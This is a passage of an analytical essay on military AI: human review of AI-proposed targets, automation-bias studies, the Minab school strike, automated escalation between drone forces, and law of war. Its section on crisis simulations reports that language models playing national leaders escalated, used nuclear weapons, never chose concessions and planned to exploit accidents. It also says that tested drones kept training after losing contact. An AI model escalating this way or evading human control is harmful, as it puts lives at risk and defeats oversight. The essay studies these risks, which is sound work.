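| Cut reviews from four minutes to three | 7 minutes | Each case gets a quarter less time |
| Let software decide half the cases | 3.5 minutes | Nobody reviews those cases |

Adding a reviewer works best, but qualified people with the authority to approve attacks are scarce. Shortening the review needs no extra staff, and a tired reviewer can do it without telling anyone. The reviewer would probably cut the minute for consulting a second source, since people tend to look at the picture first. At 90 seconds per case, the average wait falls below one minute, so a headquarters that measured only waiting times would count the shorter review as a success.

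Reviewers can also approve several proposals at once. For example, an operator might approve a whole column of vehicles with one button press. Approving a list of five buildings this way is riskier, because a reviewer who finds the first four proposals convincing may hardly look at the fifth.

If software decides some of the cases, a force would normally give it those with the highest confidence scores and leave the rest to people. This guards against errors that come with low scores. But if a database wrongly lists a building as a barracks, every program that relies on it can misidentify the building with a high score.

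The force can also raise the software's threshold so that 12 proposals arrive each hour instead of 14, which brings the wait back to 16 minutes. The software will then miss some real targets, but every remaining case gets its full four minutes.

### Experiments on following a machine's advice

More time helps only if reviewers use it to question the machine's recommendation. Automation bias can lead them to accept the recommendation even when they have time. Psychologists distinguish errors of commission, where a person follows wrong advice, from errors of omission, where a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning.

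*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) studied how readily people change their minds on a machine's advice, surveying 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. Participants had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy. After five practice rounds with feedback, they completed ten rounds with part of the aircraft hidden and seven or ten seconds to answer.

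In most rounds, an adviser then offered an identification that was randomly right or wrong, and participants could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser as either an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and as either thoroughly tested or still in training.

People changed their answers 23% of the time when they had the chance. How often they did so on an AI's advice depended on their background in AI, measured by an index of knowledge, familiarity and experience. The estimated rate was 20% for people with the least background, rose to 25% for people with more, and fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn had predicted this pattern, arguing that people who know nothing about AI distrust it, people who know a little overrate it, and people who know a lot understand its limits. Participants also changed their answers more often in harder rounds and less often if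 they had done well in practice.

Changing an answer to follow advice could be sensible, because in practice participants correctly identified an average of only 2.65 aircraft out of five, little better than guessing. Few people had much background in AI, and only 25 of about 9,000 answered both knowledge questions correctly, so the fall at the top of the curve is less certain than the rise at the bottom.

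For *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 members of the public from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They measured mistakes only in the easier rounds, where participants could check the advice against the picture.

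| | Cadets | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Followed wrong AI advice | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Did not follow correct AI advice | 44.4% | 45.1% |

These percentages include rounds with both correct and wrong advice. A statistical model that adjusts for practice scores, age, sex and attitudes to AI predicts that, when the AI was wrong, 8.3% of cadets' answers and 18.2% of the public's would follow its advice. The cadets were also nearly twice as likely to change their answer for a thoroughly tested adviser as for one still in training, which is what a military would want.

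The result is encouraging, but it doesn't show that military training caused the difference. The public took the survey in 2022, before chatbots made AI familiar to many people, and the cadets took it three years later. The cadets were volunteers from one country, while the public sample came from nine. The cadets were also much better at the task, getting 77% correct in practice compared with the public's 52%, though the model adjusts for this.

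Neither experiment tested errors of omission. Both may also understate the danger with reliable software, because the advice they gave was wrong about half the time. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which found that people make more automation-bias errors when a system is consistently accurate than when its accuracy varies. A reviewer whose software has been right 500 times in a row has much less reason to check the next case carefully, and may well miss an error.

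### When people trust the machine too little

People can also die when operators reject a correct machine identification. According to Kahn and colleagues, the combat system of the USS *Vincennes* correctly identified an Iranian airliner as civilian in 1988, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification and shot the aircraft down. An officer who had trusted the machine more might have saved the people on board.

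Kahn and colleagues conclude from their experiment that distrust is more common than excessive trust, because both groups failed to follow correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. However, their figures probably exaggerate the distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, with AI advice in 44% of them, which makes about 519 rounds with advice. The comparison uses 516, so it appears to include rounds in which the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. A cadet who was right, saw that the AI agreed and kept the answer would then count as having rejected correct advice.

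Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that their measure cannot separate distrust from confidence in one's own answer. This problem doesn't affect the count of people who followed wrong advice, since those people had to change a right answer to a wrong one. The experiment suggests that reducing one kind of mistake need not reduce the other. The cadets resisted wrong advice better than the public did, but by the study's measure they were no better at accepting correct advice.

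### The Patriot and Lavender

In 2003, during the invasion of Iraq, US Patriot air-defence batteries shot down a British Tornado and a US Navy F/A-18, killing three people. Horowitz and Kahn attribute the accidents partly to failures in the Patriot's automated tracking and in the system that tells friendly aircraft from enemy aircraft and missiles. Human errors compounded these failures, and the organisation's established practice was to rely on the automated settings.

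That practice matters more for later systems than the particular fault. A crew that believes a missile is incoming has very little time, and if its training and routines favour the automatic setting, overriding it takes unusual confidence. The crew may have had the authority to refuse but not the time or independent information to use it.

Israel's use of Lavender in Gaza, to search databases of suspected fighters and recommend people as targets, raises the same problem on a larger scale. In April 2024 Yuval Abraham reported in +972 Magazine and Local Call, citing six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers, that the army relied heavily on lists of recommended targets and had shortened its checks. According to The Cove, staff reportedly treated the system's output as equivalent to human analysis and approved recommendations after 20 seconds, a pace at which one reviewer could clear 180 an hour.

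The Israeli military acknowledged that Lavender existed but described it as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources. It said its systems were "designed to aid human analysis, not to replace it" and called the published figures baseless. Kahn and colleagues also think the early reports that operators had only seconds to decide were probably wrong. Citing later reporting by The Washington Post, they say the army used Lavender as it did because of the level of confidence its commanders had chosen to accept.

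The evidence doesn't settle how long the reviews took. But if Kahn and colleagues are right, much of the responsibility moves from hurried operators to the commanders who set the acceptable level of confidence. A reviewer may apply that level carefully in every case and still approve many wrong targets. The Cove argues that an army using AI recommendations on this scale needs a written procedure for human approval, whether reviewers have 20 seconds or 200, and should be able to show it to an independent reviewer.

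### The school in Minab

By mid-October, the Pentagon's inquiry into the strike on the girls' school in Minab on the first day of the Iran war had been nearly complete for months, according to officials cited in The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*. Hegseth's advisers still planned to withhold the report until after the November elections. Most of what the public knows about its findings comes from unnamed officials who spoke to Bloomberg, whose account other outlets have summarised.

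#### What went wrong

The school stood on land that had once been part of a military compound, and the main US targeting database still listed it as an Iranian Revolutionary Guards facility. The Free Press Journal's *Minab School Strike* reports that satellite pictures showed walls and entrances separating it from the military area by about 2017, and a football field and brightly painted structures the following year. In 2019 a US analyst recorded some of the changes, but in a system not connected to the main database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, citing the Los Angeles Times, also identifies the analyst's missed note and the unconnected systems as the central failures.

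Later checks could have caught the error. But President Trump's order for an overwhelming opening assault left less time to finalise the targets, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Zee News' *Did AI and preventable intelligence errors cause the Minab school strike* reports that staff used Maven to do hours of work on target lists in minutes. The Pentagon had cut its teams for reducing civilian harm, and no one from those teams reviewed the site.

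Buildings don't move, so striking quickly gained little here. Spending ten minutes checking each of the first day's 1,000 targets against a current satellite picture would have taken about 167 working hours, or roughly one day for 20 analysts. Such a check would probably have revealed the school.

#### The role of AI

Some Central Command staff expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence, according to officials involved in the inquiry. If so, they made an error of omission by treating no warning as evidence that the intelligence was sound. Palantir replied that it is not responsible for the underlying data or for finding faults in it, and that there is no evidence its software was to blame.

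Other sources put less blame on AI. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* says three people told CNN that, for the sake of "expediency", staff had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, although the Pentagon's target-development platform contained such alerts. In March, the sources for Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* blamed people working with outdated information. The accounts may concern different programs or different kinds of warning. If staff did dismiss alerts about this site, haste explains the strike better than misplaced trust in software.

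No public evidence shows that AI chose the school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* says so explicitly and describes AI as one part of a process run by people. In *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026), senior officials say that Maven helped to identify the most important targets and choose the weapons. The Decoder mentions earlier reports that Anthropic's model Claude, working within Maven, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. But The New York Times (2026) reported that Claude does not directly create targets but helps to identify points of interest. None of these accounts establishes whether software put the school on the target list or moved it up the ranking.

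A UN fact-finding mission judged the strike more severely in September. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission concluded the school building was the intended point of impact. According to the Straits Times' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran*, the mission also found that US forces relied on intelligence about a senior commander at the site without adequately verifying it. The mission called this reckless and found reasonable grounds to believe it was a war crime. The US State Department rejected the findings. The summaries of Bloomberg's investigation focus on the outdated database entry and do not mention a commander, a difference the Pentagon's report might resolve.

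### Who answers for an error

On paper, the commander is accountable under the revised US targeting doctrine, including for compliance with the law of war and the rules of engagement, NDTV reports. The Cove relies on the similar principle of command responsibility, which requires commanders to prevent and punish violations by their subordinates. It points out that Australian commanders would have to answer for recommendations they had neither built nor reviewed and could not fully audit.

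This rule is clear but hard to apply when the approval was nominal. Suppose an officer approves a false target after 20 seconds, having seen only the software's picture of the situation. The military could punish the officer, who could hardly have found the mistake, but if it excuses the officer because the software was wrong, there may be nobody to hold accountable.

A fairer approach is to hold responsible whoever made a proper review impossible. A commander who demands 180 approvals an hour has in effect limited each review to 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues similarly argue that if standard procedures require staff to trust an algorithm more than its accuracy warrants, the fault lies with senior decisions rather than individual bias. Those who maintain a database should answer for an entry they failed to correct, and a company should answer if it hid a fault or overstated what its product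 could do. The officer remains responsible for anything visible in the time available and for not refusing when that was possible.

At Minab, each party can blame someone else. The analyst had recorded the changes. The staff expected the software to find inconsistencies, and the company says that was not its job. According to The Free Press Journal, people familiar with Palantir's contracts told Bloomberg that the government is responsible for the quality of the data, but that users can come to expect more from a system than its contract promises. A force could prevent some of this by naming, before an operation, the person who must confirm the age of the intelligence on each target. Whether an error is also a crime depends partly on whether someone knowingly took an unreasonable risk.

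### Testing the remedies

A minimum review time addresses hurried approval. If every case must take at least four minutes, one reviewer can approve no more than 15 attacks an hour, however many the software proposes. The force then has to add reviewers or accept fewer attacks, because commanders can't hurry the reviewers. But a reviewer can wait out the four minutes without looking at anything, so the rule also needs to specify what to check. It can't apply to a missile that will arrive in 40 seconds, but for fixed sites such as the one in Minab, the delay would make very little difference.

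A second reviewer helps if they work independently of the first. If each reviewer misses 20% of wrong targets and their misses are unrelated, both miss only 4%. At Minab, two people looking at the same old picture would probably both have approved the strike. The second reviewer should therefore use a different source and should not see the first decision beforehand. Adding a reviewer also means refusing more legitimate targets. If each reviewer wrongly refuses 10% of them and either can block an attack, together they refuse 19%.

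The Cove suggests requiring approval from a second authority only above some threshold, such as a high estimate of civilian harm. This saves time, but the estimate may depend on the same faulty data. If the database lists a school as a military facility, the estimate may be too low to trigger the second review.

**Limits on area and duration** let people make decisions before time is short, and they still work after a drone loses its link. They also reduce the number of civilian objects that the software can mistake for targets, which the earlier base-rate example showed to be very effective. They do not protect a site inside the boundary that is wrongly listed as a target. A planner who had drawn the limit around the old compound in Minab would have included the school.

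An abort function is useful when something changes after approval, such as when a child runs towards the target. To use it, the operator needs a working link, a clear picture and enough time. A drone flying at 15 metres per second covers its last 200 metres in about 13 seconds. If the video lags by three seconds, the operator has about ten seconds to notice the child, decide and send the command. The operator can do this for only one drone at a time. An abort function also does not help if the approval was a mistake and the operator has not realised it.

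Logs can show that a force's reviews have become a formality, though too late to save anyone in the attack they record. The Cove proposes a record for every strike based on an AI recommendation, naming the model, its confidence score, the checks staff made and any doubts about the training data. The record would be more useful if it also included review times and refusals. If a reviewer has approved all 500 proposals in an average of 20 seconds each, the force should investigate. The software may have been right every time, though, and the log alone can't show whether the reviewer would have noticed an error. Someone also has to read the log and act on it, as the analyst's unread note from 2019 shows.

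Logs leave unclear how often a reviewer misses errors, but trainers can measure this by planting proposals they know are wrong and counting how many the reviewer catches. If a reviewer catches 59 in a row, the trainers can be 95% confident that the reviewer misses fewer than 5% of errors of that kind. Planted errors also give reviewers a reason to stay alert when the software is nearly always right. Trainers should also include unusual proposals that are correct, or reviewers may learn to refuse anything odd.

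A force that planted errors during real operations would need a reliable way to keep the test cases from reaching the weapons. The test cases would also lengthen the queue. In the earlier example, adding one planted case for every 20 real ones raises the average wait from 16 minutes to 21 at 12 proposals an hour, and from 56 minutes to more than three hours at 14 an hour. A force therefore has to add reviewers before it can test them this way during operations.

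The West Point results provide some indirect support for training, but Kahn and colleagues did not compare trained and untrained cadets. The Cove offers its proposals as examples for units to try and gives no trial results. One proposal is a set of five questions for the legal officer, including whether the target can be verified as lawful without relying on the AI. That question is a good one, but a legal officer with 30 seconds to answer all five would have an average of six seconds for each.

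Software can do part of the checking as well. After the strike on the school, Palantir added functions to Maven that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and they have found some anomalies, according to a person quoted by Bloomberg. These checks are probably worthwhile because they take little time. But staff who, even before Maven had these functions, expected it to catch old data may rely on it even more now, so somebody needs to measure how many errors it misses.

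### People also make mistakes under fire

Defenders of greater automation can point out that people under fire are often poor judges. The crew of the *Vincennes* overruled a machine that was correct, and the members of the public in Horowitz and Kahn's experiment identified barely half the aircraft correctly even without time pressure. If a machine makes fewer mistakes than a frightened 20-year-old, insisting on human judgement could lead to more deaths.

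This is a serious argument against letting people decide alone, but a weaker one against letting them veto an attack. A reviewer who can only block the machine's proposals cannot directly cause a wrong attack that the machine would not have made. On Kahn and colleagues' account, the *Vincennes* would not have fired if both the person and the machine had been required to identify the target as hostile. The same rule would not have saved the aircraft in 2003 if the crews accepted the Patriot's identification without question.

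Reviewers can also block attacks that should go ahead. In a hypothetical example, software proposes 1,000 attacks, of which 50 are wrong. Reviewers catch 30 of the 50 but also refuse 95 of the 950 correct ones. In a town, preventing 30 wrong attacks may easily be worth losing 95 correct ones, particularly if the force can try again the next day. For a ship under missile attack, 95 wrong refusals would be disastrous. The value of human review therefore depends on the consequences of blocking a correct attack, as well as on whether reviewers or software make more mistakes.

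To find out how much human review helps with a particular system when time is short, researchers would need to give the same cases to software alone, to trained crews alone, and to crews reviewing the software's proposals. They would need to know the right answer to each case, include civilian objects, and make the software's errors as rare as they are in practice. They should also vary the review time, for example by allowing 20 seconds, 90 seconds or four minutes, and count wrong attacks separately from wrong refusals. If crews caught no more errors in four minutes than in 20 seconds, a minimum review time would be pointless, and the force should first give reviewers better information. If they caught many more, commanders would know roughly how many more wrong attacks they were accepting by shortening the review.

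## When two automated forces face each other

A force can test its own reviewers and software but not an opponent's. If both sides let their drones fire back automatically, the outcome depends on how two sets of rules interact, and each side has seen only its own rules.

### How reasonable rules produce a fight

In an invented example, two countries patrol opposite banks of a river with armed drones. Both forces have programmed their drones to escort intruders away, return fire and help nearby drones that come under attack. The northern drones also treat a fast approach within 100 metres as an attack, and the southern force's drones attack the enemy's launch site after losing three drones. Each force has one operator on the loop.

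| Time | What happens | Could a person still stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | Jamming corrupts a northern drone's position, and it drifts across the river | Yes, if its operator notices and recalls it |
| 10 s | A southern drone flies at it to escort it back | Yes, the southern operator could hold the escort back |
| 14 s | The northern software treats the approach as an attack and shoots the escort down | Hardly, with four seconds to understand and react |
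| 17 s | A second southern drone returns fire, and both sides' nearby drones join in | Only by halting one side's drones while the other side's keep firing |
| 60 s | The southern software counts its third loss and sends drones to the northern launch truck | Yes, the southern operator has had 43 seconds since the return fire began |
| 75 s | The drones hit the truck and kill two soldiers | No, the leaders can only decide whether to retaliate |

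Neither commander chose to kill anyone over a navigation error, and both sides could confirm from their logs that the software had followed its rules. The officers who wrote those rules had far more time to decide than the operators did. If the southern officers had required a person to approve any attack on the ground, the fight would probably have destroyed only drones.

The size of each reply determines whether such a fight grows. Suppose the northern software sends an average of 0.8 drones for every attacking drone, and the southern software sends 1.5. If the south attacks with ten drones, the north replies with eight, and the south then replies with 12. Each full exchange multiplies the size of the fight by 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2, so after ten exchanges it is about six times as large. The fight shrinks only if this product is below 1, so even though the northern force has chosen a restrained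 rule, it would need a ratio below about 0.67 against this opponent.

Testing may not reveal the problem. If northern engineers simulate the border with their own software on both sides, the product is 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, so every simulated fight dies out. They would need to test against many rules an opponent might plausibly use.

Politics can make the rules harder to change. In a fictional scenario from *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025), leaders tighten their drones' automatic "red lines" to look tough in negotiations. Once fighting starts, they hesitate to loosen them because that would look weak to their own public. Nearly everyone dies, an outcome Critch and Tsimerman present as a possibility to avoid, not a forecast. Leaders could plausibly be reluctant to back down in a much smaller conflict too.

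### The comparison with the flash crash

CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* lists "flash wars" among the dangers people fear from military AI. The term recalls the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when US share prices plunged within minutes and recovered most of the loss soon after. Automated trading programs had reacted to falling prices and to one another's trades. The fall in a major futures contract stopped after the exchange's software paused trading in it for five seconds.

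Like the river patrols, the trading programs each followed their own rules, and nobody had chosen the combined result. But the exchange could pause everyone at once because all trading in that contract passed through it. Nobody has that power over two hostile forces. If the northern commander stops the northern drones, the southern ones may keep shooting.

Another difference is that exchanges cancelled many trades made at absurd prices after the crash, while a soldier's death can't be reversed. Falling prices also attract buyers, who help to end the fall, whereas a weakened army may invite further attacks.

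A fight between small drones will usually spread more slowly than a market crash caused by trading programs. A program can trade many times a second, while a drone has to fly to its target and soon runs out of ammunition or battery. People may therefore have a minute or two to stop a drone fight, but they would have less time in an exchange of missiles or cyberattacks.

### The speed race as a game

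A government that understands these risks may still automate its forces. CNAS (2021), a Washington think tank, warns that competitive pressure could make governments feel they must hand control to machines, even though people might then lose control of escalation and find it harder to end a war. American writers have called such fighting "hyperwar", and Chinese scholars write of a battlefield "singularity".

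In a game that models this pressure, two countries each choose either a slow force, where a person approves every attack, or a fast one, which attacks automatically. If both are slow, each country's payoff is 6. Each fast force lowers both countries' payoffs by 2 because it makes an accidental war more likely. If only one country is fast, it also gains 3 from its advantage, and the slower country loses another 3. In each cell below, the northern country's payoff comes first.

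| | South slow | South fast |
|---|---|---|
| **North slow** | 6, 6 | 1, 7 |
| **North fast** | 7, 1 | 2, 2 |

If the south is slow, the north gets 7 by being fast and 6 by being slow. If the south is fast, the north gets 2 by being fast and 1 by being slow. The north therefore does better with a fast force in both cases, and so does the south. This is a prisoner's dilemma, in which they end up with 2 each although both would get 6 if both stayed slow. A promise to stay slow won't hold by itself, because each country gains by breaking it, so an agreement needs inspections and penalties.

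The result depends on the assumption that being the only fast country brings a gain of 3, which exceeds the loss of 2 from extra risk. If the gain is only 1, both 7s in the table become 5s. A country then does better by staying slow against a slow opponent, with 6 instead of 5, but still does better by being fast against a fast one. This is a coordination problem with two stable outcomes, both slow and both fast. Each country has reason to stay slow only if it believes the other will too.

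If the north thinks the south will be slow with probability *q*, a slow force is worth 6*q* + 1(1 − *q*) on average and a fast one is worth 5*q* + 2(1 − *q*), so the slow force is better when *q* is above one half. But if the loss from being the only slow country is 7 instead of 3, perhaps because a surprise attack could destroy most of its air force, *q* has to be above about 83%. Two countries that both prefer slow forces could then easily end up with fast ones out of fear.

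That confidence is hard to gain by inspection, because the same drone can often attack with or without approval, depending on its software settings. An inspector who sees a drone set to require approval doesn't know whether it will still be set that way hours later.

A country can also reduce its fear without trusting the other. If it has spare drones and has spread out its bases, so that being slower lowers its payoff by only 1, then in the coordination version of the game it does better with a slow force whatever its opponent does.

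Governments can automate defence but still require human approval for attacks, which may reduce the risk of accidental war without giving up much protection.

### RAND's 2020 wargame

The best-known experiment on these questions is a wargame that RAND, a US research institute, published in 2020 in *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines*. It was set in a future East Asia where China was the dominant power, the United States, Japan and South Korea tried to balance its power, and all of them had AI and autonomous systems.

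The Sasakawa Peace Foundation, a Japanese think tank, has described the game move by move. During a joint exercise, the United States and Japan set their ships' missile defences to fully automatic, and China only watched. China's AI then sent one destroyer to blockade one Japanese port. The American side couldn't see the point of the blockade, and it failed. China turned to unrestricted submarine operations, which sank an uncrewed Japanese cargo ship, and shot down uncrewed aircraft that were hunting its submarines.

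The United States and Japan decided this was unacceptable and sank a crewed Chinese submarine. China answered with a large missile attack on their fleets, causing damage and casualties. The fleets withdrew and China declared victory. The American side said it would have considered attacking Chinese aircraft carriers if the game had continued.

RAND concluded that the speed of autonomous systems had led to inadvertent escalation. In RAND's interview *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), the report's lead author Yuna Wong said the machines had escalated in ways that people "didn't expect and couldn't manage". But the moves the Foundation describes seem to be at least as good evidence of misunderstanding as of speed. The Foundation blames the unclear reasons behind the machines' behaviour and the low psychological threshold for attacking something without a crew. It also describes the sinking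 of the submarine as a decision by the United States and Japan, not an automatic reply.

Players also showed resolve by changing how autonomous their systems were. A commander who switches to automatic fire as a threat gives up some chances to stop a fight just when a fight is most likely.

RAND expected the least escalation when people decide and machines fight, and the most when machines decide and people are in the line of fire. The United States and Japan were closer to the safer arrangement, but it left them reacting to China's moves. This matches the fear of being the slower side in the speed game. Still, this was a single wargame, and different players might have stopped at the blockade.

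*Artificial Instinct AI vs. Human Decisionmaking in a Simulated Taiwan Strait Conflict* (National Security Institute, 2024) describes a later game that compared a US security council led by AI with one led by people. The team playing China was more willing to move aggressively against the AI-led council. Americans played the Chinese side, so their choices may be weak evidence of what Beijing would do.

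### Language models in simulated crises

Drones on a river would probably follow fairly simple rules. Language models are more likely to matter at headquarters, where they could propose responses after the drones have fought. From 2024 to 2026, researchers tested how these models behave when they play national leaders.

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues had eight copies of the same model play eight nations for 14 turns. In each turn, the copies chose from 27 actions, from trade talks to nuclear attack. The researchers tested five models, with ten runs in each of three scenarios, and scored each action from −2 for de-escalation to 60 for nuclear use.

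All five models escalated at first, and none showed a statistically significant de-escalation over the whole game. In a scenario that began without conflict, GPT-3.5's average escalation score rose from about 10 to 26. In some runs the score jumped by more than half in a single turn, and the researchers could not easily predict these jumps. Nuclear attacks made up about 0.2% of GPT-3.5's actions in that scenario, while GPT-4 and Claude 2.0 launched none. A version of GPT-4 without safety training chose them about 7% of the time.

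These models are now obsolete. Rivera and colleagues called their study a proof of concept, and it had no human players for comparison. In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) compared 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, with three OpenAI models in the same US–China crisis scenario. Halfway through the scenario, a US autonomous weapon misfires and causes casualties among Chinese maritime militia.

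GPT-3.5 chose 16 of 21 possible actions about as often as the experts did, while GPT-4 matched them on ten and GPT-4o on nine. The newer models thus resembled the experts less, and were also more likely than the experts to use the autonomous weapon, though only for automated targeting. Telling a model that its players were pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference, so the model could not stand in for a particular enemy leader. Learning how accurate the weapon was or how well its crew had trained had no significant effect on the experts' choices either.

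In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested newer models, although companies have since replaced these too. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played 21 nuclear crises against one another or copies of themselves, totalling 329 turns. Both sides moved at the same time, each announcing an action and then secretly choosing what to do. They used tactical nuclear weapons in 64% to 86% of their games, depending on the model. The models could choose from eight concessions, ranging from a minor one to complete surrender, but no model chose any.

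Payne's study included accidents like the one on the river. With a small probability, the program replaced a model's choice with a more aggressive action, and only that model was told. Accidents occurred in 86% of games. Opponents could not tell an accident from an attack, and some models produced plans to exploit the confusion, for instance because the other side might now treat them as reckless. Twice, an accident raised an already extreme choice by GPT-5.2 to all-out nuclear war, the top of the scale.

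Time limits also changed behaviour. GPT-5.2 was restrained and lost all four of its games without a deadline, but it escalated much further in the eight games with one and won six of them. The deadlines belonged to particular scenarios, so Payne cannot fully separate their effect from that of other scenario details. Even so, a force that tests a model only in slow crises could misjudge how it behaves in fast ones.

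Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, object that these games show how language models behave, not how people behave in a crisis. They think the models escalate partly because of the texts they were trained on. Classic works on nuclear strategy cover threats much more than backing down, and governments exaggerate their resolve in public to deter enemies. This is a strong objection to using the games to predict human wars, but it matters less for predicting how two headquarters might behave if both relied on such models.

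The results also depend on how researchers design the game. RUSI's *AI Will Not Start Nuclear War* describes simulations by Leo Keay, who gave a model military doctrine and historical cases and made it weigh escalation against restraint. Over hundreds of runs, nuclear use usually stayed limited, and the most common endings were stalemates, pauses or bargaining. Keay's article gives no percentages, so it is unclear how much his results differ from Payne's. Together, the studies are better evidence that a model can escalate unexpectedly than of how often one would do so in a real headquarters.

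### The case that automation can calm a crisis

A government can tolerate the loss of a drone more easily than the loss of a crew. In June 2019 Iran shot down an uncrewed US Global Hawk, and President Trump called off a retaliatory strike. He said that killing an estimated 150 people would not be proportionate to the loss of a drone. In RAND's game, too, the first human deaths "really raised the temperature", according to Wong.

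However, the same reasoning can encourage people to attack drones more often. In the game, uncrewed losses led step by step to the sinking of a crewed submarine. Drones may therefore make incidents more frequent, even if each one is less dangerous. Their overall effect depends on whether fights between machines spread to crewed forces.

Automatic missile defences are a better argument for automation. Warships and armoured vehicles have carried them for decades, and these defences have not set off a chain of automatic attacks between states. They have failed terribly at times, as when Patriot systems attacked friendly aircraft in 2003. But a system that destroys only an incoming missile doesn't attack the force that launched it. In the river example, its reply ratio is zero, so the product is zero whatever the other side's software does. The Sasakawa Peace Foundation considers such defences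 less risky than automatic offensive weapons, especially when a person can intervene.

A defending force may also have no realistic alternative to letting software fire. If 20 attack drones appear 1.5 km away, flying at 30 metres per second, they will arrive in 50 seconds. A person who needs ten seconds to approve each shot can approve shots at only five drones in that time. This is a convincing reason to let software shoot at drones diving on a base, but not to let it attack the place they came from, because that attack can usually wait for a person's decision.

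The distinction is less clear for armed patrol drones, which can switch quickly between self-defence and attack. The northern drone on the river shot down an escort that its software had misidentified as an attacker, so a rule that allowed only self-defence would not have prevented the first shot.

### Safeguards between opponents

A hotline would be too slow to stop the fight on the river, which lasted about a minute from the first shot to the soldiers' deaths. It could still help prevent further fighting while northern leaders decide whether to retaliate. The southern side would have to convince them that nobody had ordered the attack on the truck, though a guilty government would say the same. Sharing flight records would make the claim easier to believe but might also reveal how the software works. RAND expects machines to be worse than people at understanding signals, especially signals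 of de-escalation, so the call should reach a person with the authority to switch the drones off.

**Agreed distances** work before anyone fires. If both sides keep their drones 1.5 km from the river, two drones flying straight at each other from those limits at 15 metres per second need 100 seconds to meet, which gives both operators time to notice and turn them back. But if jamming causes each drone to calculate its position as 1 km further back than it really is, only 33 seconds remain. The distance has to allow for navigation errors, which will be largest when both sides are jamming heavily. Each side can watch the other's drones on radar, so breaches are easier to detect than a secret change of software.

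With an automatic ceasefire default, drones stop attacking after a set time or number of shots unless a person orders them to continue. Payne's results are a reason to make this a fixed rule, because if a headquarters relies on a model that never proposes a concession, staff may not see a pause among their options.

Such a default can help even if only one side has it. If the northern drones had stopped firing before the southern software counted its third loss, the attack on the truck would not have happened. But stopping first could be disastrous against a deliberate attack, and an enemy who knows the limit can keep attacking until the drones stop. A force can reduce this danger by keeping the exact limit secret and exempting systems that only intercept incoming weapons. It would still lose some drones that it could have saved by firing longer.

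## Rules on human control of force

A ceasefire default or an agreed distance from a border works only if governments adopt it, but the law of war already binds them. That law places its duties on people, so if a drone is used in a war crime, the criminal is a person, such as the commander who sent it, and not the drone.

### The law that already applies

The rule of distinction requires attackers to attack only fighters and military objects. Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. The rule on precautions requires attackers to do everything feasible to verify a target and limit civilian harm, and to call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is civilian or the harm would be excessive. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions, a 1977 treaty, contains these rules. The United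 States has never ratified it but accepts distinction and proportionality as customary law, which binds states without a treaty.

Distinction sometimes requires little judgement about the surroundings. An enemy tank is a military object wherever it stands, although a person or machine still has to identify it as an enemy tank. Deciding whether a van or a soldier lying in a ditch may be attacked requires much more judgement.

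Proportionality always depends on context. A strike on a rocket launcher may be lawful in an empty field and unlawful beside a crowded clinic. The military advantage also varies, because destroying a launcher that is about to fire on a town matters more than destroying one that has run out of rockets. The law gives no formula for weighing that advantage against civilian lives. Software can estimate how many people are nearby, but a person has to decide in each case whether the expected harm to them is excessive compared with the military advantage.

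Approving an attack before the moment of impact can be lawful, as when air staffs plan strikes on bridges days ahead or an artillery officer decides before firing. But advance approval relies on a prediction that the facts will not change much. The duty to call off an attack is harder to reconcile with advance approval, because someone has to notice the change and be able to reach the drone. A force that expects to lose contact with the drone should arguably take more care beforehand, for instance by limiting the attack to a smaller area and a shorter period.

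Article 36 of the protocol requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The Cove notes that Australia's defence AI policy of March 2026 commits the country to such a review when it acquires a system, and that legal scholars are debating whether decision-support software needs another review after an update. The same question arises for drones, because the units that Scaleout tested in June 2026 kept training after losing contact with the laboratory. A lawyer could have reviewed only the version in use at takeoff.

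Governments also want these reviews done quickly. A Pentagon memorandum, described in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, calls for legal reviews of counter-drone weapons to be completed generally within 10 days after reviewers receive the necessary information. Ten days may be plenty for a net launcher, but it is enough for recognition software only if the lawyers receive good test results, including false-alarm rates from several kinds of terrain.

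### What Directive 3000.09 requires

Deputy Defense Secretary Ash Carter issued Directive 3000.09, the main US policy on autonomous weapons, in November 2012. The central sentence of the current public version, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2023), requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The original, the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012), has almost the same wording.

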